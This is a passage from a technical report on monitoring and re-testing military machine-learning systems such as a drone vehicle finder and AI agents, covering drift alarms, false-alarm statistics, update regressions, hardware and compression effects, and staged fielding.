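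Analysts can save some of this work by choosing carefully which cases to check. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that picks the cases whose answers would most reduce the uncertainty of an estimate. But these cases are not a random sample. If analysts check mostly hard frames, the measured share of vehicles found will be lower than the true share, so the office should keep a separate random sample or correct for the selection.

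Late answers delay detection. Oda's own monitor needed 1,300 cases to detect a changed relation when the right answers arrived at once, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but it applies to each check. If nothing changes for a year and the office runs 52 separate weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

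1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

or 93%, and the office should expect two or three of them. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the general reason: ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. They don't hold for someone who looks every week and stops when the figures look bad.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 52, which gives each check about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%, but it makes each check less sensitive, so catching the fall to 80% in a single check takes about 113 cases instead of 58.

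Sequential methods instead add up evidence from one week to the next. A simple one keeps a running score *M*, which starts at 1 and changes after every verified vehicle:

*M*ₙ = *M*ₙ₋₁ × *p*₁ / *p*₀ if the model found vehicle *n*

*M*ₙ = *M*ₙ₋₁ × (1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀) if the model missed it

*M*ₙ is the score after *n* vehicles, *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ is the lower rate. With rates of 92.5% and 80%, each vehicle found multiplies the score by about 0.86, and each miss multiplies it by about 2.67. The alarm sounds when *M*ₙ reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the false-alarm rate the office accepts. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the limit is 20. If the true rate is still 92.5% and the cases are independent, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it (Ville's inequality).

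A week with four misses in 20 raises the score from 1 to about 5. A second such week raises it to about 25, which triggers the alarm. If the rate is 80% from the start, the alarm sounds after a little over 40 cases on average, fewer than the fixed test needs.

Good weeks shrink the score. After ten of them it may be a few millionths, so a decline that starts then takes about ten weeks to detect, because the score has to rise from that low value. To avoid this delay, engineers usually reset the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. The monitor will then eventually give a false alarm, and the office can control only how often that happens. With a limit of 1,040, the monitor averages at least 1,040 cases before a false alarm, which is a year's worth at 20 a week, and it detects a fall to 80% in four to five weeks.

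### When the guarantee fails

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a more elaborate monitor with the same 1/*α* limit on five real data streams, including weather and road traffic. If the data had met the monitor's assumptions, about 7 of 135 runs should have contained a false alarm, but all 135 contained at least one alarm. Some of those alarms could have been responses to real changes, so Han and Qu also ran the full system on artificial data with no drift, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The monitor's input was the errors of a system that kept adjusting itself, and those errors were not independent. On independent artificial scores, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

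Verified vehicles can have the same problem, since ten trucks in one convoy under one dust cloud are closer to one case than to ten. The office can count a convoy once or spread its sample over many flights. Han and Qu also recommend running a monitor on data known to be free of change and counting its alarms. For the vehicle finder, the office could replay footage from the acceptance test in random order. This takes a day or two and would catch a badly set monitor before analysts learn to ignore it.

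*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) used 16 data streams to compare ten detectors that track a model's errors. The detectors generally did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones, so a decline caused by a slowly scratched lens should be harder to detect than one caused by a new camera. The false-alarm rate also depended heavily on the monitored model. On one stream, the same detector averaged about 238,000 cases between false alarms with one model and about 1,400 with another. An office therefore can't rely on the false-alarm rate in a vendor's brochure, and it has to measure the rate again after retraining the vehicle finder.

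Average detection times can also be misleading. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that they include only the changes a detector caught. A detector that misses every difficult change can therefore appear fast.

### Estimates without verified answers

If nobody can verify enough cases, the office can estimate accuracy from the model's own outputs. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence score. If the scores average 0.9, the model is presumably right about 90% of the time. Like the confidence threshold described earlier, this estimate is reliable only while the scores match the model's actual accuracy.

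*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on coastal radar recordings made at Yantai, China, over three days and in a range of sea conditions. The team trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70. Estimates of the error rate based on average confidence were off by 32 percentage points on average, weighting recordings with low and high error rates equally. A version with a calibrated threshold was off by 27 points. Both methods were least accurate when the detector performed badly, which is when an office most needs them. The detector stayed confident while making mistakes, so the estimates missed the decline.

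The team's own method compares the mix of answers the detector gives with the mix of right answers in the training data. It was off by 2 to 4 points, depending on the version, or 6 to 10 when the detector had to tell five classes apart. That is a big improvement, but the method relies on the mix of right answers staying about the same. If half the training frames contain a vehicle and the unit moves to a road where only a fifth do, the method could put a perfect detector's error rate near 30%, because the detector would correctly give a different mix of answers. The test covered three days at one radar site, which is too little data to show how often this would happen.

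Other methods make different assumptions, but every estimate of this kind needs some, as *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) points out. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes reweighting, which gives old verified cases more weight if they resemble current inputs. Like the earlier sum for dust and clear air, it can't handle a change in the right answers, such as the new rule on pickups. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, general-purpose model as a reference, because estimates based only on the first model inherit its biases. This helps as long as the two models don't make the same mistakes.

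An office may need only an alarm, which is easier to produce than an accurate estimate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, built a monitor that keeps many slightly different versions of a model's final layer. It measures how much their answers differ from the model's, and raises an alarm when the largest difference is unusually high. With false alarms held to 10%, it detected a harmful change in tissue images from other hospitals 89% of the time with 10 images and 99% with 50. On a set of everyday photographs, where the change was subtler, it detected the change 40% and 74% of the time. Results on heart patients were erratic, and the monitor did worse with 20 cases than with 10.

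Label-free methods are useful for deciding which video people should check first, but they are too unreliable to justify keeping a system in service when the hand counts have stopped.

### Conditions particular to military use

Hospitals usually learn what happened to their patients, but a military may not learn whether its model was right. Zang and colleagues note that non-cooperative targets are hard to verify at the time, and that labelling radar echoes takes manual checks, several sources or later analysis. The data that can be verified may also leave out the model's misses. After a strike, someone may examine what was hit, but nobody examines a truck that the model never marked. If the model marks 700 of 1,000 trucks and also 10 tractors, checking only those 710 marks gives a success rate of almost 99%, even though the model missed 300 trucks.

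When communications are poor, the unit has to do some of the monitoring itself. A day's figures (vehicles checked, vehicles missed, a histogram of contrast, the model version) fit into a short text message, while the video may have to wait for a courier. If the link is down for two weeks, headquarters can learn of a decline two weeks late, so the unit needs the authority to restrict the system without waiting for headquarters. Headquarters should also set a deadline for receiving the figures, because otherwise it could mistake a broken link for a month without alarms.

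The supplier's engineers may not have clearance to see the footage that triggered an alarm. Government staff must then label it, and may be able to give the engineers only a description. An army may also not want to store training footage on a drone that could crash behind enemy lines. The monitor that Nguyen and colleagues built suits such a drone because it needs no training data once it is in service. It also needs little computing power, since it only runs the model on new inputs and never retrains it. A small onboard computer could run the monitor on one frame a minute, and the heavier analysis could be done after landing.

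An enemy can work against the monitor as well as the model. Crews can hide trucks in ways that don't change the picture's contrast, so a contrast test raises no alarm even as the model misses more vehicles. They can also burn smoke on empty roads to set off alarms until the unit stops trusting either the alarms or the vehicle finder. A patient enemy could change its habits so gradually that a baseline updated every week shifts with them. Richard and colleagues warn that updated baselines can absorb a slow decline, and recommend pairing them with a fixed reference and keeping enemies from learning the limits. Choosing video at random for hand checks also helps, because the enemy can't predict which video will be checked.

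### Monitoring agents

A decline is harder to detect in an agent than in the vehicle finder because an agent's results vary from run to run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, five times each under identical conditions. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of the tasks moved between score bands (pass, partial or fail) across the five runs. A single run after an update, whether it passes or fails, is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent has declined.

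Testers need a baseline before the agent enters service. To get one, they fix the model version, settings, tools and starting memory, and run each task many times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three things to record: how consistently the agent succeeds, whether it takes similar steps, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also uses the chance that several runs in a row all succeed. For example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will complete five independent runs in a row only 59% of the time.

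Such baselines require many runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calculates that detecting a ten-point fall in the success rate takes about 100 runs per task, or 5,000 for a suite of 50 tasks. In the paper's experiments, a sequential test needed only 22 runs, but the agents passed every run, which lets such a test stop early. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs.

Comparing behaviour can reveal changes that don't affect the success rate. Bhardwaj summarised each run as a "fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing things like the steps taken and the length of the output. A test on these fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural differences, while the success rate stayed at 100%. This is promising for early warning, but none of those differences had made an agent fail, so the experiment doesn't measure how well fingerprints predict harm.

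One behaviour worth tracking in the agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of nearby ships is how often it checks weak radar contacts with a second sensor. If that rate fell from 40% of such contacts in its first week to 15% in its eighth, someone should find out why.

If the agent uses a model on a supplier's computers, the model needs monitoring too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) cites a 2022 study, from before large language models were common, that found significant shifts in a third of the online machine-learning services it tested. It also describes a project that ran a set of benchmark questions on five language models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes sending a fixed set of prompts at intervals and adding up the evidence of change as results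 come in. It also describes a rival method that uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next words are almost equally probable, so that a small change in the model can change the answer. Either method would give a program office a way to notice an unannounced update.

Monitors can detect a change without knowing the correct answers by comparing the fielded agent with the frozen copy of the certified agent, described earlier as a substitute for a missing re-test trigger. In that example, two runs of the copy differed on 6% of inputs. Replaying about 180 inputs is enough to detect a rise to 12% between the copy and the fielded agent, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 90% chance of detection as before. A computer could replay that many overnight.

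During a replay, the copy must have no way to send real orders or move real sensors, so testers feed it recorded replies. Richard and colleagues note that a replay is only as faithful as what was recorded. If the copy requests a radar reading that the fielded agent never requested, there may be no reply to give it. Recording the raw sensor feeds solves part of this problem but takes far more storage. Testers can also count the unanswered request as a difference, since the two agents requested different data.

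### What an alarm should trigger

The disruption from a false alarm depends mostly on the response. Weekly checks with a 5% false alarm rate produce an average of between two and three false alarms a year. If each one leads to two days of extra hand checks, the office loses about five working days a year, but if each one takes the vehicle finder out of use for two weeks, the unit goes without it for about five weeks. The first response to an alarm should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to undo, unless the possible harm is severe.

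Automatic responses to alarms can themselves cause harm. In Han and Qu's experiment, each alarm made the forecasting system adapt faster and reset part of its internal state. During a difficult stretch of the weather data, alarms came every five to ten steps. With one forecasting model, the peak error was about 12 times that of the same system without the monitor, and with two others the system broke down completely. Han and Qu traced the breakdown to the reset. A vehicle finder that retrained itself after every alarm could fail in a similar way, particularly if an enemy was setting off the alarms.

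Two limits work better than one. At the lower limit, analysts check more video, which will often show that nothing is wrong. At the higher limit, the commander restricts use while the office investigates. Further alarms while an investigation is open should go into the same file, since they probably have the same cause. For the vehicle finder, the plan might be:

| Alarm | First response | If the check confirms a problem |
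|---|---|---|
| Frame contrast has shifted | Technician inspects the lens and camera record; analysts verify 60 recent vehicles | Treat as a fall in detection rate |
| Detection score passes the lower limit | Analysts double the hand checks for two weeks | Commander has analysts watch all the video |
| Detection score passes the higher limit | Commander has analysts watch all the video; office reopens the risk assessment | Roll back, retrain and re-test, or withdraw |
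| Analysts reject more than one mark in three | Senior analyst reviews a sample of the rejected marks | No target may rest on a mark until the office finds the cause |
| No figures by the set date | Office contacts the unit | Unit falls back on the restrictions for an expired assessment |

For the armed version of the drone, this sequence is too slow. If a verified case shows that the drone selected a tractor as a target, the commander should first stop it from attacking and then investigate, because a needless pause does much less harm than a second wrong target.

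Investigators then have to find out what kind of change took place. Oda suggests retraining if the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, keeping the model if only the inputs have changed, and collecting new data if old and new inputs hardly overlap. In Oda's simulations, retraining when only the inputs had changed used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Retraining after the relation changed raised accuracy on one data stream from 60% to 86%.

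However, the rule would give the wrong answer for the vehicle finder in dust. Dust changes the video but not what counts as a truck, so under the rule, the office would keep the model even though it now misses 30 vehicles in 100. Oda's simulated models were still accurate on the new inputs, but the vehicle finder never learned to recognize trucks in dust. Before the office decides against retraining, analysts should count the misses separately for dusty and clear video.

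## Experiments on updates, hardware changes and changed conditions

Retraining a vehicle detector on dusty footage can make it less accurate over farmland. Researchers measure such losses by running the old and new versions on the same cases and comparing their outputs case by case. They study the effects of hardware changes by keeping the model fixed and changing the processor, the number format or the camera.

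### Updates that fix some cases and break others

Suppose testers show both versions the same 1,000 vehicles. The update finds 70 that the old version missed, but misses 50 that the old version found:

| | New version finds it | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version finds it | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version misses it | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The detection rate rises from 90% to 92%, but the update also introduces 50 new misses. If 40 of those are trucks parked under trees, an analyst who has learned to trust the finder in woodland would now miss trucks that it marked last month. A report with only the two detection rates would make the update look like an improvement across the board.

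Researchers call the 50 broken cases negative flips. Some researchers report them as a share of all cases (5%), and others as a share of the cases the old version got right (5.6%).

The measure comes from work on image models. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of one network trained on the same photographs, differing only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on about 5% of all images, with no gain in accuracy. Even replacing a much weaker network from years earlier caused new errors on 3%.

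Developers can reduce new failures during training. When Yan and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right, new failures fell from 6.4% to about 2.4% of images, and the overall error rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Averaging the answers of many models brought new failures down to 1.7%, but needed about 15 times as many weights, which is too many for most drones. *ELODI* (2022) notes that the remaining failures include both borderline cases and mistakes that the new model makes with high confidence, so checking only low-confidence marks would miss some of them.

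Language models show the same pattern, with much larger differences between tasks. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open models on six tests. These are some of their results:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Old right answers that the new model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School maths | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
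| Llama 3 to 3.1 | School maths | +4.8 points | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Short programs | +15.0 points | 24 of 186 (12.9%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Hard multiple choice | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Contest maths | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

Lucky guesses partly explain the high figures. On the multiple-choice test, the older Qwen model answered about 41% of the questions correctly. If it knew 35% of the answers and guessed the rest from ten options, roughly half of its successor's new failures could be questions that the older model had only guessed correctly. Sheng and Lu also tested small models from 2023 to 2025 and ran each one only once per question.

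*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) put each of 2,000 questions to both the old and new versions of a model ten times, to separate real changes from chance. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but it did reliably worse on about 10% of the questions and reliably better on 11%. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, with about 13% of questions worse and 15% better. The Llama update did worse in physics and the Qwen update did worse in law, while both improved in the other subjects tested. The same update could therefore help a staff lawyer and hinder an engineer, or the reverse.

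The evidence for losses is weaker for Qwen than for Llama. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random, the shuffled Qwen data often showed as many declines as the real data. The Llama declines passed this check.

An easily computed signal that predicted which answers an update had broken would save a lot of testing. Sheng and Lu tried several, including the model's confidence and the difference between the old and new versions' word probabilities, but none worked across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three cases they examined, the best signal caught between 29% and 40% of the new failures, and overall accuracy clearly improved in only one case. A program office can use such signals to decide which cases to review first, but it still has to run the tests.

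### Updates to agents and the software around a model

An agent depends on instructions and tools that its builders tuned to one model, so switching to a better model can make the whole agent worse. In *AgentSPEX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, first with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and then with version 4.6. One agent's success rate fell from 78.0% to 71.2%, a loss of 34 tasks, which is too large to attribute to chance. The other two fell by 1.2 and 0.2 points, well within ordinary variation. The most stable agent was the team's own, and the team did not isolate the cause of the large drop. Still, the result is a good reason to test the assembled agent as well as the model inside it.

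Updates can change the form of a model's answer in ways that cause failures, even when the content is right. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that new model versions added explanations where the user had asked only for code, wrapped their output in extra data or answered in the wrong programming language. A person can ignore extra text, but a program that expects only a list of map coordinates may stop working. In the same trial, one function passed every test but failed a security test the next day, although no update had been announced. The paper suggests that the supplier may have made an unannounced change, but a single failure could also be ordinary variation between runs.

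Fine-tuning a model or merging it with another can also make it worse. *ReCatcher* (2025) tested code-writing models after fine-tuning, merging and new releases, and found that merging one with a general-purpose model worsened the logical correctness of its programs by up to 18%.

### The same model on different processors

A model with unchanged weights can give different answers because computers round numbers, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, rounding removes each small number and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. The order of addition inside a graphics processor depends on the processor's type, the number of processors sharing the work and the batch size, which is the number of requests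 they handle together.

In an image model, a rounding error usually changes a score only slightly. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. When two candidates are almost tied, rounding can decide which one it writes, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four unchanged language models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. They switched off random choice, so each model always picked its most probable next word. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. The contest has only 30 questions, so each answer moves the score by more than three points. On a 500-question test, the same model's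 standard deviation was about one point.

Switching between two 16-bit number formats can also change a model's outputs. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed only the format on identical hardware, and between 49% and 100% of the outputs changed, depending on the model and test. For one model, 19% of school maths answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only 26% of that model's programs were identical in both formats, but 98% had the same test outcome, because programs can be written differently and still do the same thing.

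Testers replay a frozen copy of an agent to find out whether the fielded agent has changed. If the copy runs in another number format, much of the difference may come from rounding. The program office should therefore record the processor, number format and software libraries along with the model version. Du and colleagues tested a partial remedy, in which the computer repeats the final step in 32-bit arithmetic whenever two candidate words are nearly tied. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

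A customer of a hosted model can't control most of this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the supplier's servers group requests from many users, so the batch can depend on how busy the service is. The paper also cites experiments in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs, even with random choice switched off.

### Compressed models

Small onboard computers often run a compressed model, for example one that stores its numbers in 8 bits, which allow only 256 values. Engineers pass sample images through the model to find the range those values must cover. If they get the range wrong, the model still runs without an error message.

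Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Moving Like a Human*, found this fault in a detector that looks for people from a small drone. They scored it on both finding people and avoiding false detections, with 1 as a perfect score. The 8-bit detector scored 0.361 with one method of setting the range. With another method and the same weights, it scored 0.694, almost as high as the uncompressed version. The first method had smoothed away rare large values that the detector needed to judge a person's size.

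Compression can also disable a model completely. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a compressed detector returned no detections because one scale had to cover both object positions and confidence scores. If 256 values must cover positions from 0 to 640 pixels, each step is about 2.5, so every confidence score between 0 and 1 rounds to zero, even with better sample images.

Other conversions barely lowered performance. In *A Novel Compression Framework for YOLOv8* (2025), converting an aerial detector with standard software lowered its score from 28.3 to 28.1 out of 100. Removing part of the network had a larger effect, lowering the score to 26.6. In *UAV-Assisted Real-Time Disaster Detection Using Optimized Transformer Model* (2025), switching to 16-bit numbers lowered accuracy by about 1.9% on one set of images and hardly at all on two others.

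The method used to convert a model to fewer bits affects accuracy at least as much as the number of bits. In *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026), engineers converted bird classifiers to 8 bits in several ways and tested them on 1,882 photographs. Retraining a model for 8-bit use gave 89% accuracy, a simple conversion gave 85%, and converting a version of the network modified to suit 8 bits gave 15%. The engineers kept the 16-bit model.

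*Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026) found that compression reduced accuracy substantially more on drone images than on everyday photographs, especially for small objects, and that retraining recovered only part of the loss. A truck seen from a high-flying drone is a small object, so testers should measure the compressed vehicle finder on the drone's own computer, because the version scored on the developer's workstation may in effect be a different model.

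### A new camera

The closest experiment to the camera swap used mobile phones. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room and had them photograph the same pictures of bottles, bags and purses. One fixed model then classified the photographs. Its accuracy was similar for all five phones, between 59% and 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the images, it was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. (Swapping one camera for another would affect fewer images than that, because the figure counts any disagreement among five.)

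To find the cause, the team saved the same raw photographs at different compression qualities, which changed whether the model was right for 7.6% of them. Using different file formats did so for almost 10%, and switching between two programs that turn raw sensor data into a finished picture did so for 14%. The team found no evidence that the phones' processors mattered. This doesn't contradict the results for language models, because an image classifier gives only one answer, so an early difference can't change later words.

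For the vehicle finder, testers should track more than the camera hardware. A software update inside the same camera, or a video link that compresses more when the signal is weak, can also change the model's answers, and a parts log may not show either change. Training can also help. Cidon and colleagues cut the disagreements by up to about 75% by adding varied versions of the images to the training data.

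### New places, weather and viewing angles

An often-repeated military example is a US Air Force experiment. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) also reported the story that December. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor with a slanted view. It then received data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence indicated 90% accuracy.

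The figures are a general's recollection at a public event, with no published test report or sample size. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account doesn't show which change lowered accuracy. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy in real conditions, but Simpson was talking about a test. His account is good evidence that confidence can stay high when accuracy collapses, but it gives little basis for estimating how often that happens.

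Maven, the Pentagon's system for identifying objects in imagery, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeats. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Military Times gives no human figure for bad weather, which makes it harder for people to see too, so it is unclear whether the gap between Maven and the analysts widened. That comparison matters because users judge an AI tool against how the work went before they had it, as the National Academies committee expected.

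Jafari and colleagues have published the design of their drone experiment and newer results. They trained a popular detector, YOLOv8n, and their own much smaller one on the same mixture of images. On a test made by placing people into unseen background video, YOLOv8n scored 0.886 and the smaller detector 0.694. On real drone photographs held back from training, YOLOv8n scored 0.103 and the smaller detector 0.444. The people in those photographs mostly appeared smaller, and the team had an interest in its own design winning. Still, an office that used only the first test would have chosen the detector that did worse on real photographs. An office that relies on a stored test set to judge a vehicle finder update can make the same mistake.

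Testers can separate the causes that the Air Force test mixed together by changing one thing at a time. For the vehicle finder, they need video from both cameras over both landscapes, which makes four sets of recordings. Running the old and new models on all four would show whether the new model is worse in general or only with the new camera in dust.

### How far civilian results carry over

Most of these experiments used civilian models and data, but the mechanisms carry over well to military systems, which use the same kinds of neural network and often the same processors. Rounding works the same way on a military computer, and retraining can change which mistakes a model makes, whatever the images show.

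The rates carry over much less. After an update, a language model failed on 29% of the exam questions it had previously answered correctly. The equivalent figure for the vehicle finder could be lower, since adding dusty footage to an existing training set is a smaller change than moving to a new generation of model. It could also be higher for small or hidden vehicles. None of these experiments included an enemy trying to cause mistakes, and researchers are more likely to publish a striking failure than a dull success.

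The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes as one reason testers struggle to generalize even from their own results. Program offices can use the civilian studies to choose what to test, but they need their own footage to decide whether an update passes.

### A re-test procedure

Someone first has to classify the change, because that determines which tests can reveal a problem. For the vehicle finder and a hosted language model, the choices might be:

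| Change | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| Security patch that should not affect the model | Replay a fixed set of stored video; the marks should match exactly |
| New processor, driver or number format | Replay all stored video on the new equipment |
| New camera, or new image software inside it | Fly both cameras over the same roads |
| Retrained model | Replay stored video from every region, and add new footage of what the update should fix |
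| Move to a new region | Collect and label video there, then run the present model on it |
| New version of a hosted language model | Repeat the tests for every job, including the format of the answers |

Testers can use stored video to test a new model but not a new camera, because the old camera recorded it. If a patch that the office classified as harmless changes any marks, the classification was wrong and the office should treat the patch as a change to the model.

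Rerunning every test after every change would take too long, so the office needs a smaller permanent set of tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small set of core tasks and earlier failures, which runs automatically whenever the model, its standing instructions or its reference documents change. Testers compare the results with earlier ones but don't require identical wording. For the vehicle finder, the trucks under trees would be added to this set as soon as someone noticed the problem. Old cases should stay in the set because a later update may cause the same failures again.

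Testers then compare the versions case by case. In the example with 1,000 vehicles, the versions disagree on 120, and the update is right on 70 of those. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Testers should also review all 50 cases that only the old version got right. This takes about four hours at five minutes per case, and it is the step most likely to reveal a pattern in the errors, such as 40 of the 50 involving trees.

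Reviewers of more complicated work need to be experts. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the errors in AI-made attack plans from a 2025 experiment were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. An automatic test that checks only whether a plan is complete would miss such errors.

There is some evidence that a strict comparison prevents damage. *SAGE* (2026) studied agents that keep revising their own stored skills. With a simple acceptance rule, the accepted revisions made agents fail up to 36.5% of the tasks they could already do. A rule that compared results task by task and required statistical evidence of improvement cut that maximum to zero and reduced new failures in 19 of 20 combinations of model and test. Final scores also rose by almost nine points on average, so the stricter rule did not hold the agents back by rejecting too many good revisions.

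When answers vary between runs, testers need to repeat the test, as they do for an agent's baseline. In Cacioli's study, single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were noise. Three runs per question were enough for fairly stable scores. The vehicle finder needs less repetition because a fixed image model on the same computer should give the same marks for the same video.

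### What a clean test proves

Some mistakes should almost never happen, such as the armed drone choosing a tractor as a target. Suppose testers show it 300 tractors and it chooses none. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is about 0.049. A drone that chose 1% of tractors would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing, which is what testers mean when they put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Lower limits need many more trials:

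| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials in total, with no further failure, to support the 1% limit. They have to plan for this before testing starts, because adding trials until the results look good would weaken the evidence.

Even at the 1% limit, a drone that sees 50 tractors a day would choose one every two days on average. The test rules out rates above 1%, but it can't show that the true rate is much lower.

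The trials must also reflect the conditions of service. Three hundred frames of one parked tractor are close to a single trial, and 300 tractors in clear air provide no evidence about performance in dust. If 30 of the 300 were in dust, a result with no failures shows only that the failure rate in dust is below about 10%. Repeated testing makes the test less protective. If the supplier sent twelve updates in a year and each truly had a 1% failure rate, the chance that at least one would pass a 300-trial test is about 45%.

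### Trying the update in limited use

Even a good test leaves out conditions that nobody thought of, so the office can try the update on a small scale before every unit gets it. The safest way is to run both versions on live video without showing the new version's marks to analysts. Reviewers can then concentrate on where the two versions disagree, which in the example means 120 vehicles out of 1,000, plus any false marks. They would still miss the 30 vehicles that neither version detects, so some random checking has to continue.

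Next, one unit can use the new version for real work while the others keep the old one. This also shows how analysts react to the update. If the update is meant to find trucks in dust, a quiet unit over farmland would be a poor choice. Thirty flights have a 96% chance of revealing a fault that occurs on one flight in ten, but only a 26% chance of revealing a fault that occurs on one in a hundred. A limited trial is therefore good at finding common faults, but it can't replace the larger test.

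Richard and colleagues list staged fielding as one way to gather evidence about agents that can be obtained only in service. Staged fielding is harder when an agent has memory, because four weeks of use show only how it behaves with four weeks of notes. The office could keep one unit a few months ahead of the rest, so that problems from accumulated memory appear there first.

Before the trial, the office should decide which results would end it, and it should keep the old version ready. Going back becomes harder as people get used to the update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested language models that judge search results, found that returning to an older version can break substantially more cases than a successful upgrade did. Likewise, among the 1,000 vehicles, a rollback would recover the 50 that the update lost but lose the 70 that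 it gained. If the problem is limited to trucks under trees, the commander may do better to keep the update and have analysts check wooded areas themselves until the developer fixes it.

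## What fielded systems and accidents show about updates and maintenance

An update that passes its tests and a limited trial is useful only after units install it. Installation comes late in a process that starts with data from the field and ends when the military retires the system. Accidents and wartime records can show which steps fail, although most cases have several causes and militaries publish only some of the facts.

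### From field data to retirement

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, shows the early steps of an update. In remarks C4ISRNET reported in 2018, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, described a button labelled "train AI". An analyst who saw the software mark a palm tree as a person could press it to save the video frames from just before and after the error. Staff sent the frames out of the theatre, people relabelled them, and the developer retrained the model. The new version could be back in the field in about a day.

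Such a button collects only the mistakes that analysts notice, so the new training set also needs randomly chosen video that people have checked from start to finish.

Labelling takes a lot of work. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. At 30 seconds an image, that is about 83 hours for one person. Maven gave some of this work to airmen awaiting security clearances. That was a sensible use of their time, but a new airman may not be able to tell an armoured truck from a bulldozer under snow, so someone experienced should relabel a sample and compare the results.

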